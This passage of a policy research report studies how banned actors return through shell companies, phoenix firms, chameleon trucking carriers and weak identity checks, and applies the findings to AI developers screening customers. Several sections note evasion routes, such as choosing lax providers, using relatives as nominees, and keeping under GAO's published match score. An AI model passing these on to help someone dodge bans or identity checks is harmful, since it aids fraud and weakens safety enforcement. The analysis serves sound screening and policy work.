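A few people have gone further and set up companies. In Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016), Sharman recalls that a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR set up two in 2012, Unbelizable in Belize and Delawho? in Delaware. The provider in Belize checked the reporter's identity, while the one in Delaware asked no questions. Two purchases are too few to confirm a rate, but they show that a provider's offer could lead to a real company.

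### Ten years later

For the second round, the researchers assembled a larger pool of over 6,000 providers and reserved many of them for the bank account experiment. By October 2021 they had made just over 5,400 requests for shell companies.

| Outcome, as a share of approaches | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
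| Weaker identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

The Dodgy Shopping Count fell from 11 to 10. Governments had tightened the rules on beneficial owners over the decade, so the researchers might have expected it to rise, but they hesitate to conclude that providers had got worse. The second search was more exacting and may have brought in more firms that serve only local customers. Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak, had also closed, and new firms had opened. Neither pool is a random sample of all providers, so a change in the count may reflect different firms instead of different behaviour.

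The rise in refusals also makes the results harder to interpret, since a refused customer gets no company. But the figures effectively rule out a large improvement. Findley and colleagues point out that the main reform of the decade, public registers of beneficial owners, would not have shown up in their results, because the registers recorded what owners declared without checking it.

### Twenty-two emails

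If 10% of approaches produce an offer of an untraceable company, a buyer who sends 22 emails has about a 90% chance of at least one offer. Each approach fails 90% of the time, so all 22 fail about 10% of the time (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). If *p* is the chance of success per approach, the chance of at least one success in *n* approaches is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The same formula gives the number of emails for other customers and places.

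| What the buyer is looking for | Chance per approach | Approaches needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| No identification, offshore centres, 2010–11 | 4% | 57 |
| No identification, all countries, 2010–11 | 8.7% | 26 |
| No identification, all countries, 2020–21 | 10% | 22 |
| Uncertified identification at most, 2020–21 | 19.1% | 11 |
| Any offer, whatever the documents, 2020–21 | 24.7% | 9 |

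Even a buyer willing to show a certified passport needs to send nine emails to find a shell company provider, because most providers don't reply. A buyer who refuses to show any identification needs to send 22. The rule that providers must identify their customers therefore adds about 13 emails, or perhaps an afternoon's work, for an anonymous buyer. A shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, so the search adds very little to the price of returning under a new company.

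All of this assumes that the approaches are independent, meaning that one refusal doesn't change the chance that the next approach succeeds. That is reasonable for a buyer who picks providers at random from a worldwide list, but not if providers warn each other or something about the buyer puts all of them off. If half of all buyers could persuade one provider in five and the other half could persuade none, the average would still be 10% per approach, but a buyer chosen at random would have only about a 50% chance of success after 22 emails. Buyers can also do better than the formula implies by skipping Jersey and writing to company formation firms in Delaware, Nevada or Wyoming, where the researchers found providers especially lax.

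The calculation applies when a banned actor is looking for a shell company to present to an AI developer, or for a careless reseller, but not to the developer's own sign-up process. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a banned actor cannot approach 22 of them. Nor would 22 attempts at one developer be independent, because the developer can recognize the card and device from the first attempt.

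### Real companies and real banks

An untraceable company is more useful if it has a bank account. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, *American Journal of Political Science*, 2025) examines whether banks pay more attention to risk than sellers of companies do. This time the researchers incorporated about a dozen companies themselves. On behalf of these companies, they sent over 15,000 emails to 5,000 internationally connected banks, according to the article's replication data.

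An earlier draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), describes the design in detail. Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so the emails contained only true statements, although they did not mention that the sender was doing research. Research assistants wrote under their own names on behalf of companies whose beneficial owner was one of the three researchers. Each bank or branch got three approaches, at least three months apart.

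The researchers used a company's country of registration to signal its risk. Companies from Australia and New Zealand served as the baseline. The British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented tax havens, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented corruption, and Pakistan represented the financing of terrorism. In Pakistan, the researchers had formed a trust and were still trying to form a company two years later. Some emails also cited the rules, mentioned penalties or stated that the owner insisted on secrecy. The researchers varied the bank's potential reward by giving the company's recent business as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, since a larger customer would normally bring a bank more in fees.

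Before running the experiment, the researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results. The scholars expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk.

In their summary of the published article, Findley and colleagues report that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies in how often they engaged with a company, offered it an account or properly identified its owner. The amount of money on offer also made little or no difference, even though the largest figure was 60 times the smallest. The abstract published with the data describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk" but not to reward, and the effects as small. Even a small effect can be statistically clear in an experiment with over 15,000 emails.

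A bank that applies the same checks regardless of risk may still be strict. If it demands certified proof of ownership from everyone, companies from Pakistan and New Zealand will both find it hard to stay anonymous. But the experiment undermines the idea that banks check customers with warning signs more closely. The 2021 draft suggests that when banks did respond to the strongest signs, a demand for secrecy or a link to Pakistan, they tended to ignore or refuse the customer instead of asking for more proof. Such a response would keep out a banned actor who looks suspicious, but not one who takes care to look ordinary.

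Nonresponse is a bigger problem here than in the shell company experiments. Banks answered only 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or about 23%, according to the draft. The team had earlier sent all the banks a harmless question about their services, and roughly 75% ignored it. The team also tried to phone 95 of the silent banks and could not reach most of them. Both checks suggest that the silence was mostly habitual. The results therefore describe banks that answer emails from strangers, and a customer who visits a branch or comes with an introduction may get different treatment. As with the shell companies, an emailed offer also does not show that the bank would have opened an account.

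### Whose passport?

About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's, according to Findley and colleagues. Some banks would have accepted a passport from the research assistant who wrote the email, and an employee who checked only that a passport had arrived might not notice that it wasn't the owner's. The team followed up on ambiguous replies and counted a bank as non-compliant if it still did not ask for the owner's identification.

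Asking for the owner's passport doesn't expose a nominee who claims to be the owner, and the experiments would count a provider that accepted the nominee's passport as compliant. Firms that sell companies often also supply nominee directors, and one person may serve hundreds of companies without knowing what they do. When Sharman shopped for companies in 2009, before the large experiments, a Wyoming firm offered him an untraceable company with a bank account. He recalls in Good Authority that the firm also suggested he pay to use an employee's Social Security number.

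The share of providers asking for no identification therefore understates how easily a banned actor could get a company. An actor with a willing nominee could have accepted any offer, whatever its terms, and about a quarter of all approaches in the second round led to an offer. The identity rules add the cost of the nominee, which neither experiment measured, but they don't increase the number of emails such an actor has to send.

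### Incentives, habit and routine

The researchers compared three explanations for the banks' behaviour. The first is that banks weigh expected profit against expected punishment, which predicts that they will be warier of risky companies and keener on rich ones. The experiment found little of either. The second comes from behavioural economics, which studies the shortcuts and biases in people's decisions. It fits some of the results but sometimes predicts larger effects than the researchers saw. They lean towards the third explanation, organisational routine. Large banks write manuals and checklists so that staff don't decide each case for themselves, and staff who follow a checklist treat most customers alike.

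One result in the draft counts against routine as the whole explanation. The researchers also wrote to about 7,000 firms that form companies and help them get bank accounts. Many of these firms are tiny, some with a single employee, and have little need for manuals. If routine dulled the response to risk, they should have reacted more strongly than banks did, but they reacted even less. Weak incentives explain this better, because regulators seldom inspect or punish such firms.

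The finding about reward is also weaker evidence against the first explanation than it seems. Anyone can type "$30 million" into an email, and a bank has little reason to believe a stranger who does. The bank may have ignored the figure for that reason, and might have responded to audited accounts.

Evidence from lending suggests that incentives can change how carefully bank staff screen customers. In randomised experiments with loan officers at commercial banks in an emerging market, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) found that officers whose pay fell when borrowers defaulted put significantly more effort into screening applications. But a bank loses money on a bad loan, while it may profit for years from a customer hiding behind a shell company. Somebody outside the firm therefore has to penalise it for accepting such customers, as American providers apparently feared the tax authority might.

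The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Larger or more likely penalties should help if the problem is incentives. But if the problem is routine, penalties may only produce longer checklists, and it would be better to change what the checklist requires, for instance by adding evidence of who controls the company. An AI developer has an advantage because its sign-up software can require more proof whenever a customer shows a warning sign, without relying on a busy employee to notice.

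### Testing other gatekeepers

AI model resellers and cloud computing companies also earn money from the customers they screen. A developer or regulator could test them in the same way, by sending them matched applicants at random, some resembling banned customers, and counting how many they accept. This would measure how these companies screen customers in practice, which their written policies may not reveal.

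A test of whether banned customers can return would need to go further than the experiments on shell companies and banks. The applicants should try to complete the purchase, because an offer alone doesn't give them access. Some should be nominees with genuine passports, applying on behalf of somebody else. The tester should also keep the accounts open for a while and imitate the banned customer's pattern of use, to find out whether the gatekeeper notices anything after sign-up.

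These experiments deceive firms and take up their time, so they need a justification. Allred and colleagues estimate that each reply took a provider five to ten minutes, and argue that providers would not have answered a survey honestly. These concerns would be weaker if a developer tested its own sign-up process, or tested resellers that had agreed to tests in their contracts.

The results could also help a developer decide how many resellers to authorise. If each reseller has a 10% chance of accepting a banned customer, and the chances are independent, a banned actor who tries ten resellers has about a 65% chance of getting in. With three resellers, the chance is about 27%, or about 14% if each reseller's chance of accepting is halved to 5%.

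## Official records of phoenix companies and re-registered trucking firms

The experiments on shell companies measured how easily a stranger can get a new company, but they could not measure how many people with fines, bans or large debts go on to get one. Tax offices, company regulators and transport agencies keep records of firms that closed and firms that opened soon afterwards, and several have tried to identify which new firms are old ones under another name.

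### How a phoenix company works

Suppose a building firm owns tools and vans worth $200,000 and owes $500,000 to its suppliers, its workers and the tax office. Its director registers a second company, which buys the tools and vans for $5,000 and takes over the staff and customers. The first company is left with $5,000 and all the debts. The director puts it into liquidation, or stops filing papers until the regulator strikes it off. The creditors get at most one cent for each dollar they are owed, and the second company carries on the same business without the debts.

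If the second company instead pays $200,000, the market price of the tools and vans, the creditors get up to 40 cents in the dollar, the workers keep their jobs, and the director may have done nothing wrong. *Illegal phoenix activity*, by Anderson, Ramsay and Welsh, treats this as a legitimate business rescue, which company law permits so that people whose businesses fail can try again. In both cases, the company register shows that one company failed and another with the same director opened at the same address. It doesn't record the price paid or the director's intentions, which distinguish the lawful case from the unlawful one.

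Some directors break no law, but their companies fail repeatedly, leaving new creditors unpaid each time. The corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can disqualify such a director from managing companies for up to five years after two failures within seven years.

Besides shedding debts this way, Australian directors have escaped responsibilities including fines, product warranties, environmental duties and fire prevention, according to Monash University.

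### Australia's counts and costs

Anderson and colleagues at Monash and the University of Melbourne tried to collect every available figure on illegal phoenix activity in Australia. They concluded that nobody can reliably say how common it is or what it costs. The official counts differ greatly.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 6,000 companies | A tax office estimate that a minister quoted in 2011 |
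| 30,000 entities and more than 2,000 individuals | The tax office's watch list, as regulators heard at a forum in 2013 |
| 334,292 entities | The tax office's "candidates" in 2015, which it suspected but had not audited |
| 7,000 companies | ASIC's potential phoenix companies in 2015, which an outside data firm picked out |
| 1,545 entities | Phoenix operators that the tax office had confirmed by audit |
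| 51 directors | People ASIC disqualified in cases involving phoenix activity, according to its press releases from 2004 to mid-2014 |

Anderson and colleagues suspect that the longer lists pick up only the outward signs: a company closes, the same people start another, and creditors lose money. Those lists therefore probably include many lawful rescues. The shortest list mostly reflects how many cases ASIC chose to pursue.

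Liquidators should be a better source because they go through a failed company's books, but the form they used to report to ASIC in 2014–15 had no box for phoenix activity. They and other administrators sent 8,354 reports that year, and 78.5% alleged some kind of misconduct, but nobody can tell which ones concerned phoenix activity. Liquidators also never see many of the relevant companies. A company with no assets can't pay a liquidator, so unless a creditor pays, it lies dormant until ASIC removes it from the register. ASIC removed about 37,600 dormant companies in 2014–15, four times the number that entered liquidation or another form of administration.

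When ASIC's predecessor surveyed 390 small and medium-sized businesses in the mid-1990s, 18% said phoenix activity had affected them, and 80% said they had not reported it. The interviewers described phoenix activity as a company closing with unpaid debts and another opening a week later with the same premises and managers. That description also fits a lawful rescue, so the survey may have counted some rescues as phoenix activity.

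The accounting firm PwC estimated in 2012 that illegal phoenix activity cost businesses between A$1,784,338,743 and A$3,191,142,300 a year. The calculation relied partly on guesswork, so these figures are more exact than the method justifies. To estimate the harm to employees, PwC rated industries as low, medium or high risk and extrapolated from the ratings. It also used claims on a government fund that pays workers when their employer becomes insolvent. Anderson and colleagues point out that this fund also pays the workers of companies that failed honestly, while the workers of a dormant company cannot claim. The result could therefore be too high or too low.

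In 2018, PwC produced a new estimate of the direct cost of potential illegal phoenix activity, which was A$2.85 billion to A$5.13 billion in 2015–16. This included A$1.16 billion to A$3.17 billion in losses to other businesses, A$31 million to A$298 million in losses to employees, and about A$1.66 billion in losses to the government. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unpaid businesses, whose losses no agency records. The total is higher than in the 2012 estimate and the employees' part is lower, but differences in method could explain both changes. Neither estimate gives the number of people who return, which a developer planning for re-entry would want to know.

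In 2020 Australia created specific offences for stripping a company of assets to keep them from its creditors. Before that, prosecutors had to rely on general laws, such as a director's duty to act in the company's interests. The Australian Taxation Office's *About the Phoenix Taskforce* measures success mainly in money. In 2025–26 the office received more than 3,870 reports of suspected phoenix activity, completed over 420 audits and reviews, and collected more than A$190 million. It gives no number of prosecutions, so these results don't show whether the new offences deter anyone.

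Britain has a similar gap between losses and penalties. Its National Audit Office reported in 2024 that the tax authority estimated it had lost more than £500 million to phoenix companies in 2022–23, about 15% of its tax debt losses. Over roughly six years, the Insolvency Service disqualified more than 6,000 directors, only seven of them for phoenix activity. Some of the others may also have run phoenix companies, since it is easier to prove that a director failed to pay tax than that a new company is a continuation of an old one.

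### Twenty bus companies

There is better evidence on American truck and bus firms. A firm that works across state lines has to register with FMCSA, the federal safety regulator, which also records crashes, fines and inspections. When FMCSA orders a firm off the road, its owner can register a new one, known in the industry as a chameleon carrier.

In August 2008 a bus carrying pilgrims fell from a bridge in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 people. FMCSA had ordered its operator off the road two months earlier, and a new company had registered from the same address. At the time, an owner under such an order could register again online with the old name, phone number and officers, and FMCSA had no process for detecting it.

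Congress asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), how often this happened. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2009) compared bus companies that registered in fiscal years 2007 and 2008 with those that FMCSA had ordered off the road. It looked for at least two exact matches among details such as company name, officers, address, phone numbers, vehicles and drivers. It found 20 companies that had probably returned, equal to about 9% of the roughly 220 bus companies that FMCSA shut down in those two years.

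This is one of the few figures that comp
are returns with bans, and GAO warned that it was too low. An exact match fails if someone mistypes or abbreviates a word. FMCSA supplied driver and vehicle data only where there had been an inspection or a crash. An owner who gave false details could escape the comparison entirely. The operator in the Sherman crash had left "RD" out of its street address, and another company had translated its old name into Spanish. Both were still among the 20 because other details matched.

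Owners needed little effort or ingenuity to return. One in Texas registered a new company in a daughter's name but kept the same phone, fax and mobile numbers. In Los Angeles, the investigators found a new company operating from a shop with the old company's brochures on the counter. FMCSA had given it a satisfactory safety rating without knowing the two companies were connected. Of the 20 companies, the agency had already identified only six on its own, and five were still operating in May 2009.

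All 20 were connected to companies that FMCSA had fined shortly before shutting them down, and GAO concluded that the owners had returned to avoid paying the fines and fixing their safety practices. (None of the six owners it managed to interview admitted this.) The fines were often small. One was $2,380, but even that was far more than the $300 fee to apply for permission to operate. The larger a fine that stays with the old company, the more reason the owner has to abandon it. FMCSA officials told GAO that fines had to be high enough to deter carriers but not so high that carriers changed identity to avoid paying.

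Several owners also prepared their return in advance. One new company registered 13 days before the order against the old one took effect, and another registered eight months before. Checking these applications against a list of firms under orders would have found nothing, because the orders did not exist yet. An AI customer who expects a ban can also open a spare account beforehand. To catch it, the developer would have to compare each newly banned customer with existing accounts as well as with later applicants.

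### A match and a motive

GAO then developed a method that could cover the whole industry, described in *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012). Its analysts compared everyone who registered from 2005 to 2010 with every carrier that had registered since 1974. They first standardised spellings and abbreviations and discarded useless entries such as "none" and "unknown". Then they gave each pair of firms points for the details they shared.

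| Shared detail | Points |
|---|---|
| Company name and officer's name (both required) | 1 |
| Social Security number | 2 |
| Employer identification number, used for tax | 2 |
| Dun & Bradstreet number, which identifies a business location | 2 |
| Phone number | 1 |
| Address | 0.5 |

The weights are based on what officials said about past cases and how often each detail matched. More than 10 million pairs of carriers shared an address, so a shared address is weak evidence. Only 201 pairs shared a Social Security number. About 3 million pairs shared a company name, so a matching name counted only if an officer's name also matched.

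To pass GAO's first test, a new firm's score had to reach 1.5. The second test was whether the older firm had a motive to hide before the new firm registered. GAO counted a bankruptcy, a crash with an injury or death, a fine, an order to stop operating, an order for an imminent hazard, or a failing safety rating. One applicant in 2008 shared six details with an older firm, including its name, officer and tax number, but GAO did not count it because the older firm had none of these problems.

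Requiring a motive excludes many honest re-registrations, such as those that follow a divorce, a death or a move, but it also misses owners who plan ahead. The Texas company that opened eight months before the order against its predecessor did so six days before the inspection that led to the fine. At that point, the old company had no motive by GAO's definition unless it already had some other problem on its record. FMCSA also objected that the method could miss carriers that change identity before anyone documents a violation.

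By these two tests, 759 new applicants resembled chameleons in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. This 50% increase is weak evidence that owners had become more inclined to return. The number of applicants also rose by a third, so the share that resembled chameleons rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%. The pool of older firms with a motive was growing too, which gave each new applicant more chances to match one.

Bus companies were more likely than trucking firms to have these features, at 1.9% to 3.3% of applicants each year compared with 1.6% to 1.9%. But there were so many more trucking firms that they made up 94% of all the suspects.

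The 1.7% is the share of new applicants that looked like returning firms, while the 9% in the bus study compares returning firms with firms that FMCSA had shut down. When honest newcomers vastly outnumber banned actors, a large share of banned actors can return and still make up a tiny fraction of new customers.

### How many of the matches were real

GAO did not investigate the firms on its list, so it could not say how many were chameleons. Instead, it checked whether older firms with a motive matched new applicants more often than older firms without one. They should not have matched more often if every match came from coincidence or honest restructuring. The results for applicants in 2009 were as follows.

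| Threshold | Older firms with a motive that matched | Match rate with a motive | Match rate without a motive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2,598 | 1.25% | 0.58% | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 1,198 | 0.58% | 0.23% | 2.6 |
| 2.0 | 79 | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 54 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 2.3 |

Firms with a motive matched about twice as often as firms without one, or more, at every threshold. GAO chose a threshold of 1.5 because the ratio between the two groups was highest there, as it also was for 2010.

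These rates can be used to make a rough estimate, which GAO did not do. Suppose firms with a motive had the same rate of innocent matches as firms without one. About 470 of the 1,198 matches in 2009 would then be innocent, and about 730, or 61%, would need another explanation. The same calculation for 2010 gives 54%. On this assumption, a regulator that rejected every firm on the list would be wrong about 40% to 45% of the time.

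The true share could be lower if firms with a motive produce more innocent matches than other firms. Bankruptcy counts as a motive, but bankrupt owners often start again for honest reasons. Large fleets have more crashes and may also reorganise more often. The true share could be higher if some firms with clean official records were fleeing private debts, because their matches would not all be innocent.

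The table also shows that raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 cuts the number of matches by 93%. With a different threshold, the count of 1,136 suspects for 2010 could easily have been a few dozen or a few thousand.

GAO found that 18% of the 5,640 applicants that resembled chameleons over the six years later had a crash that injured or killed someone, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Crashes involving the chameleon-like applicants killed 217 people. This suggests that GAO's method identified dangerous firms, whatever their owners intended.

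But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. GAO did not adjust for fleet size or miles driven, and it deliberately kept applicants that never operated or soon stopped. A firm with no trucks on the road can't crash. Thousands of newcomers leave the industry shortly after applying, while people who have run a trucking business before are more likely to have vehicles and customers ready. Inactive newcomers may also explain why only 7% of the suspects later received an order to stop operating, compared with 11% of the others. FMCSA issues such orders for failing to schedule a safety audit, among other reasons, and a firm that exists only on paper may never schedule one.

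Even a perfect screen based on this method would have had a limited effect on road safety, because the suspects accounted for only 5% of the new applicants that later had severe crashes.

### What happened when FMCSA screened applicants

FMCSA began vetting new bus companies right after the Sherman crash, and began vetting new household movers the following April. Software compared each application with records of poorly performing carriers. A team of six specialists then read the application, searched the internet and state records, and asked local officials what they knew. The vetting took from a few weeks to more than two months.

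By May 2011 the team had vetted 5,777 applicants. It approved 3,248 and rejected 1,408, and another 594 withdrew. Some were rejected because they had not answered the team's questions or had bad safety records of their own, so not all of the rejected applicants were chameleons.

The remaining 527, more than a sixth of all the movers who applied, switched their applications to freight, which FMCSA did not vet. Officials believed, but could not be certain, that some movers had switched or withdrawn their applications to avoid the checks. An AI developer that verified companies but not individuals, or users of its most powerful model but not of the one below it, could expect some banned customers to switch to the unverified option.

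GAO recommended using its scores to select freight applicants for vetting, which it thought would require only two or three more specialists. FMCSA agreed with the approach but expected to need more staff than that. FMCSA's *The Implementation of a Risk-Based Vetting Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* (2013) describes a prototype called ARCHI, which applied GAO's formula to 3,742 recent applications and to known chameleons from earlier vetting. FMCSA judged the first results promising and planned to measure how often ARCHI wrongly flagged honest firms and how often it missed chameleons. It also found that new applicants often have no Dun & Bradstreet number, so one of the most heavily weighted details was frequently missing when FMCSA needed it.

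In February 2016 FMCSA extended vetting to all new applicants, including freight carriers. GAO recorded its recommendations as implemented.

### Why chameleons remained

Ten years later, members of Congress are proposing to order much of this again. The SAFE Act, which Representative Harriet Hageman introduced in February 2026, would direct FMCSA to study chameleon carriers and develop an automated tool for detecting their applications. Two senators introduced a companion bill in July, according to Transport Topics' *Senators introduce SAFE Act to target chameleon carriers*. The call for a study suggests that the sponsors do not think FMCSA knows how many chameleons there are. The evidence that the problem persists therefore comes from individual cases, industry complaints and private data, and nobody can say whether chameleons have become rarer since 2016. *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon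 carriers' true colors*, from Hageman's office, cites a figure from the data company Fusable that chameleon carriers are four times more likely to be in severe crashes.

GAO's formula helps explain why screening would leave many of them in business. An owner could form a new company with the same name and address, list a spouse as the officer and buy a new phone. The new company would get its own tax number. The name earns no points without a matching officer, so the total score would be 0.5, well below the threshold. Most of the highest-scoring details belong to the company as a legal entity, so forming a new one replaces them automatically.

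The operator in the Sherman crash might also have passed under the 2012 formula. The 2009 study linked it to its predecessor by a shared address and two shared drivers, but the formula does not count drivers. The operator would have scored 0.5 unless a tax or Social Security number also matched. GAO published the formula and FMCSA repeated it, so a careful owner could calculate a score before applying.

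A better formula would not have prevented that crash by itself, because the new company was carrying passengers before it had permission to operate. It still had to file proof of insurance and name a legal representative. Registration checks work only if someone also stops unregistered vehicles on the road. AI developers can enforce their checks more easily, because their servers can reject any request that doesn't come from an approved account.

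FMCSA also lacked the power to refuse some of the firms it suspected. In 2012 it had no authority to vet private carriers, which move their own company's goods, and they could start work as soon as they received a registration number. Private carriers made up 55% of new registrations in 2010, and private freight carriers alone made up 29% of GAO's suspects over the six years.

Once a firm was operating, FMCSA had to prove that it was a continuation of the old one. Officials in the southern states spent three to six weeks on some of these cases until a 2010 ruling made it unclear whether state or federal law applied. After that they gathered evidence for both, which took six to twelve months. Under Florida law, the same people had to be involved in both companies, so naming a spouse as an officer could be enough to frustrate a case. In New York, running the two companies side by side for a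 while could be enough. Because of the cost, FMCSA pursued only carriers with serious safety violations. The penalty for evading regulations was just $200 to $500 for a first violation.

FMCSA removed the legal confusion in 2012 by adopting a federal thirteen-factor test. But while a computer can produce a hundred suspects a month with little effort, people still have to investigate them. Heller (2026) argues in *Successful FMCSA compliance enforcement requires resources and modernization* that FMCSA has not kept up with changes in the industry since the agency was created in 2000.

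The agency's new registration system, Motus, adds identity checks, which should make it harder to register under an invented name or hide behind a changed spelling. Judging by the bus companies in the 2009 study, the checks would help with some returns but not others. The Los Angeles owner used the same Social Security number for both companies, so a verified identity would have linked them. The Texas owner who registered in a daughter's name could still have used her as a nominee. Another Texan told GAO that his daughter owned the company and he only drove for her, and an identity check would not have settled who ran it.

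The REVOKE Act, which Representatives Dave Taylor and Shomari Figures introduced in 2026, covers the registration number that every carrier needs. According to Rep. Taylor's office, the bill would require this number to be active, allow the government to issue it only after an applicant has met every requirement, and let the government deactivate it if a carrier has no valid registration. In September the bill was waiting for the House transportation committee to consider it (Alabama Political Reporter, 2026).

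The American Trucking Associations supports the bill as a way to stop carriers from operating under inactive numbers. That would make it harder to keep using an old identity after losing permission to operate. It might also delay some new firms that can now start work before anyone has examined them. But a chameleon carrier that applies for a new number under a relative's name, with insurance and complete paperwork, could meet every requirement. To refuse it, FMCSA would still have to find the connection and gather enough evidence to defend the refusal.

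## Company registers that began verifying directors

A trucking owner could escape FMCSA's comparison by altering a name or by putting a relative's name on the form. A register can make altering a name harder by verifying each director's identity and linking all of that person's companies to one permanent number. Britain's register, Companies House, has done this since November 2025. It listed 5.48 million companies in March 2026 and expected to verify six to seven million people, which makes it a very large, ongoing test of identity checks.

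For most of its history, Companies House published more or less whatever people sent it. It gained the power to query new information and clean up old entries only in March 2024, according to its *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024). *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, mentions directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. Other false entries were harder to spot because they used the names of real people. By March 2026, Companies House had removed personal details from 77,900 incorporation documents because someone had used those details without the person's consent.

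### A check, a code and a link

A director first has to prove their identity. Most use GOV.UK One Login, a free government service whose app checks a document and the user's face. Geary (2026) explains in *Millions of directors still unverified* that this can take a few minutes for someone with a biometric passport, and that people who cannot use the app can go to a Post Office. The alternative is an authorised corporate service provider, such as an accountant, solicitor or company formation firm, which checks the client and tells Companies House the result.

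Anyone who passes the identity check gets an 11-digit personal code, which they must link to every role they hold, including director and "person with significant control", the British term for a beneficial owner. According to *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* (2026), by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, someone who both runs and controls a company has to give the code once for each role. A woman who directs three companies and controls two of them would therefore use her code five times after a single identity check.

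Since 18 November 2025, the directors of a new UK company have had to verify their identities before it can be formed, and existing companies cannot appoint an unverified director. Existing directors had until their company's next annual confirmation statement, due within the following year. The people who control a new company have 14 days after it is formed to verify, so the company can apply for accounts elsewhere before they have done so.

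Identity verification makes it much harder to register an invented director, who has no passport, or to use a stolen passport, because the user's face won't match the photo. A disqualified director who once registered again with a different date of birth would now need a document showing that date. But verification exposes a bad record only if somebody checks the verified identity against it. *Companies House gains access to UK's National Fraud Database* (Liang, 2026) reports that Companies House joined the database in September 2026. This gives it more records to check identities against.

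### How many people complied

The published figures count people, roles and companies at different dates, so they do not form a single series.

| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | People with a personal code | 3.81 million |
| 31 March | Roles linked to a code | 3.74 million |
| May | Warning letters since November 2025 | 983,000 |
| End of June | Directors who had complied | 55% |
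| End of June | Persons with significant control who had complied | 42% |
| 11 November | Companies that had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statement | 88.1% |
| 18 November | Roles verified | More than 12 million |

The March figures come from Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026). There were fewer linked roles than codes, even though many people hold several roles, so a good number must have passed the identity check but not yet used their code. Until they did, Companies House could not connect them to their companies on the register.

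Spotlight on Corruption obtained the number of warning letters through a freedom of information request. Almost a fifth of the companies on the register got a letter, assuming none got two. The June percentages, which Geary quotes from official statistics, overstate how many people were late, because many of those who had not complied had not yet reached their deadline. The May figure of 183,000 controllers in default is a better measure.

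Compliance then rose quickly. *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026), published the day after the transition ended, puts it at around 90% of live companies. A week earlier, another 11.4% of companies had been "on a route towards compliance or enforcement", according to *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026). This category is loose because enforcement starts with a reminder. Companies House aims to have every company compliant or on such a route by the end of March 2027.

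A tenth of the register is about half a million companies. Some of them must be idle, and others have owners who forgot or could not get the app to work. Companies with invented directors should be in this group too, because an invented director can never pass verification, but the figures don't show how many there are. Companies House will remove many of these fakes if it strikes off the companies that never comply, but not if it only sends more letters.

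Fines have been small so far. In September 2026 a London court convicted three directors in the Insolvency Service's first prosecutions over identity verification. According to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026), the fines were £80, £166 and £307, plus costs. The largest went to a man who had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague continue acting as a director. Holding directors responsible for each other gives them a reason to press colleagues to verify. But the two unverified directors had completed the check before the hearing, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they were hiding. Companies House has since also reported disqualifications, which would be a heavier penalty for a serious offender than a fine of a few hundred pounds.

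### Who left, and why

The approaching deadline prompted people to act. In the week before verification became compulsory, Companies House accepted 18,500 changes of director, 68% more than in the same week of 2024. Changes to persons with significant control rose by 62% that week, and by 96% in the following fortnight. From 18 November to the end of March, companies filed 139,000 applications to be struck off the register, up 24% on the year before.

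These figures probably include some dishonest directors who left to avoid the checks, but a change of director can also be an appointment. Anyone appointed before 18 November counted as an existing director and had up to a year to verify, while anyone appointed after it had to verify first. Part of the rush may therefore have come from people who wanted to appoint a director before a check was required. Others were probably correcting out-of-date records, for instance by removing a business partner who had left years earlier.

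The strike-off figure is better evidence of departures. It implies about 27,000 more applications than in the same months a year earlier, or roughly 0.5% of the register. An owner who can't pass the check has a reason to close the company, but so does one who no longer uses it and doesn't want to bother verifying. Companies House also raised its fees in February 2026, which made an idle company more expensive to keep.

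Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records 815,280 incorporations, 1.7% more than the year before. Verification was compulsory for only the last four and a half months of that year, so the annual total could mask a fall in those months, but it does not suggest that the check deterred large numbers of people from forming companies.

Over the same year, Companies House blocked 9,556 applications to form companies, up from 2,302. It attributes the rise to better data checks and automated monitoring. Because the number of fraudulent applications that got through is unknown, the rise could mean that Companies House caught a larger share of them, that fraudsters submitted more, or both.

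None of these figures measures fraud, and neither does the official estimate of the benefits. Companies House says a fully verified register would be worth an extra £210 million to £400 million a year, citing the UK government's *Value of corporate transparency in tackling crime* (2024). But that study estimated the register's value to its users, and it appeared a year before verification became compulsory. In a February 2026 survey, 84% of businesses agreed that the reforms would help to reduce fraud, which shows confidence in the policy more than results.

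The National Audit Office, which independently audits government spending, is examining whether the reforms have made the register more reliable and how well Companies House works with others against economic crime. It plans to report in spring 2027.

In May 2025 Tax Policy Associates, a British research group that investigates tax and company fraud, found that 900,000 British companies had no director living in Britain, and that these companies were 17 times more likely than others to show signs of fraud. Researchers could also repeat this analysis on companies formed since November 2025, when identity checks became mandatory for new directors, to see whether signs of fraud have become rarer. This would still miss fraudsters who had learned to avoid those signs.

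### A real person and the person in control

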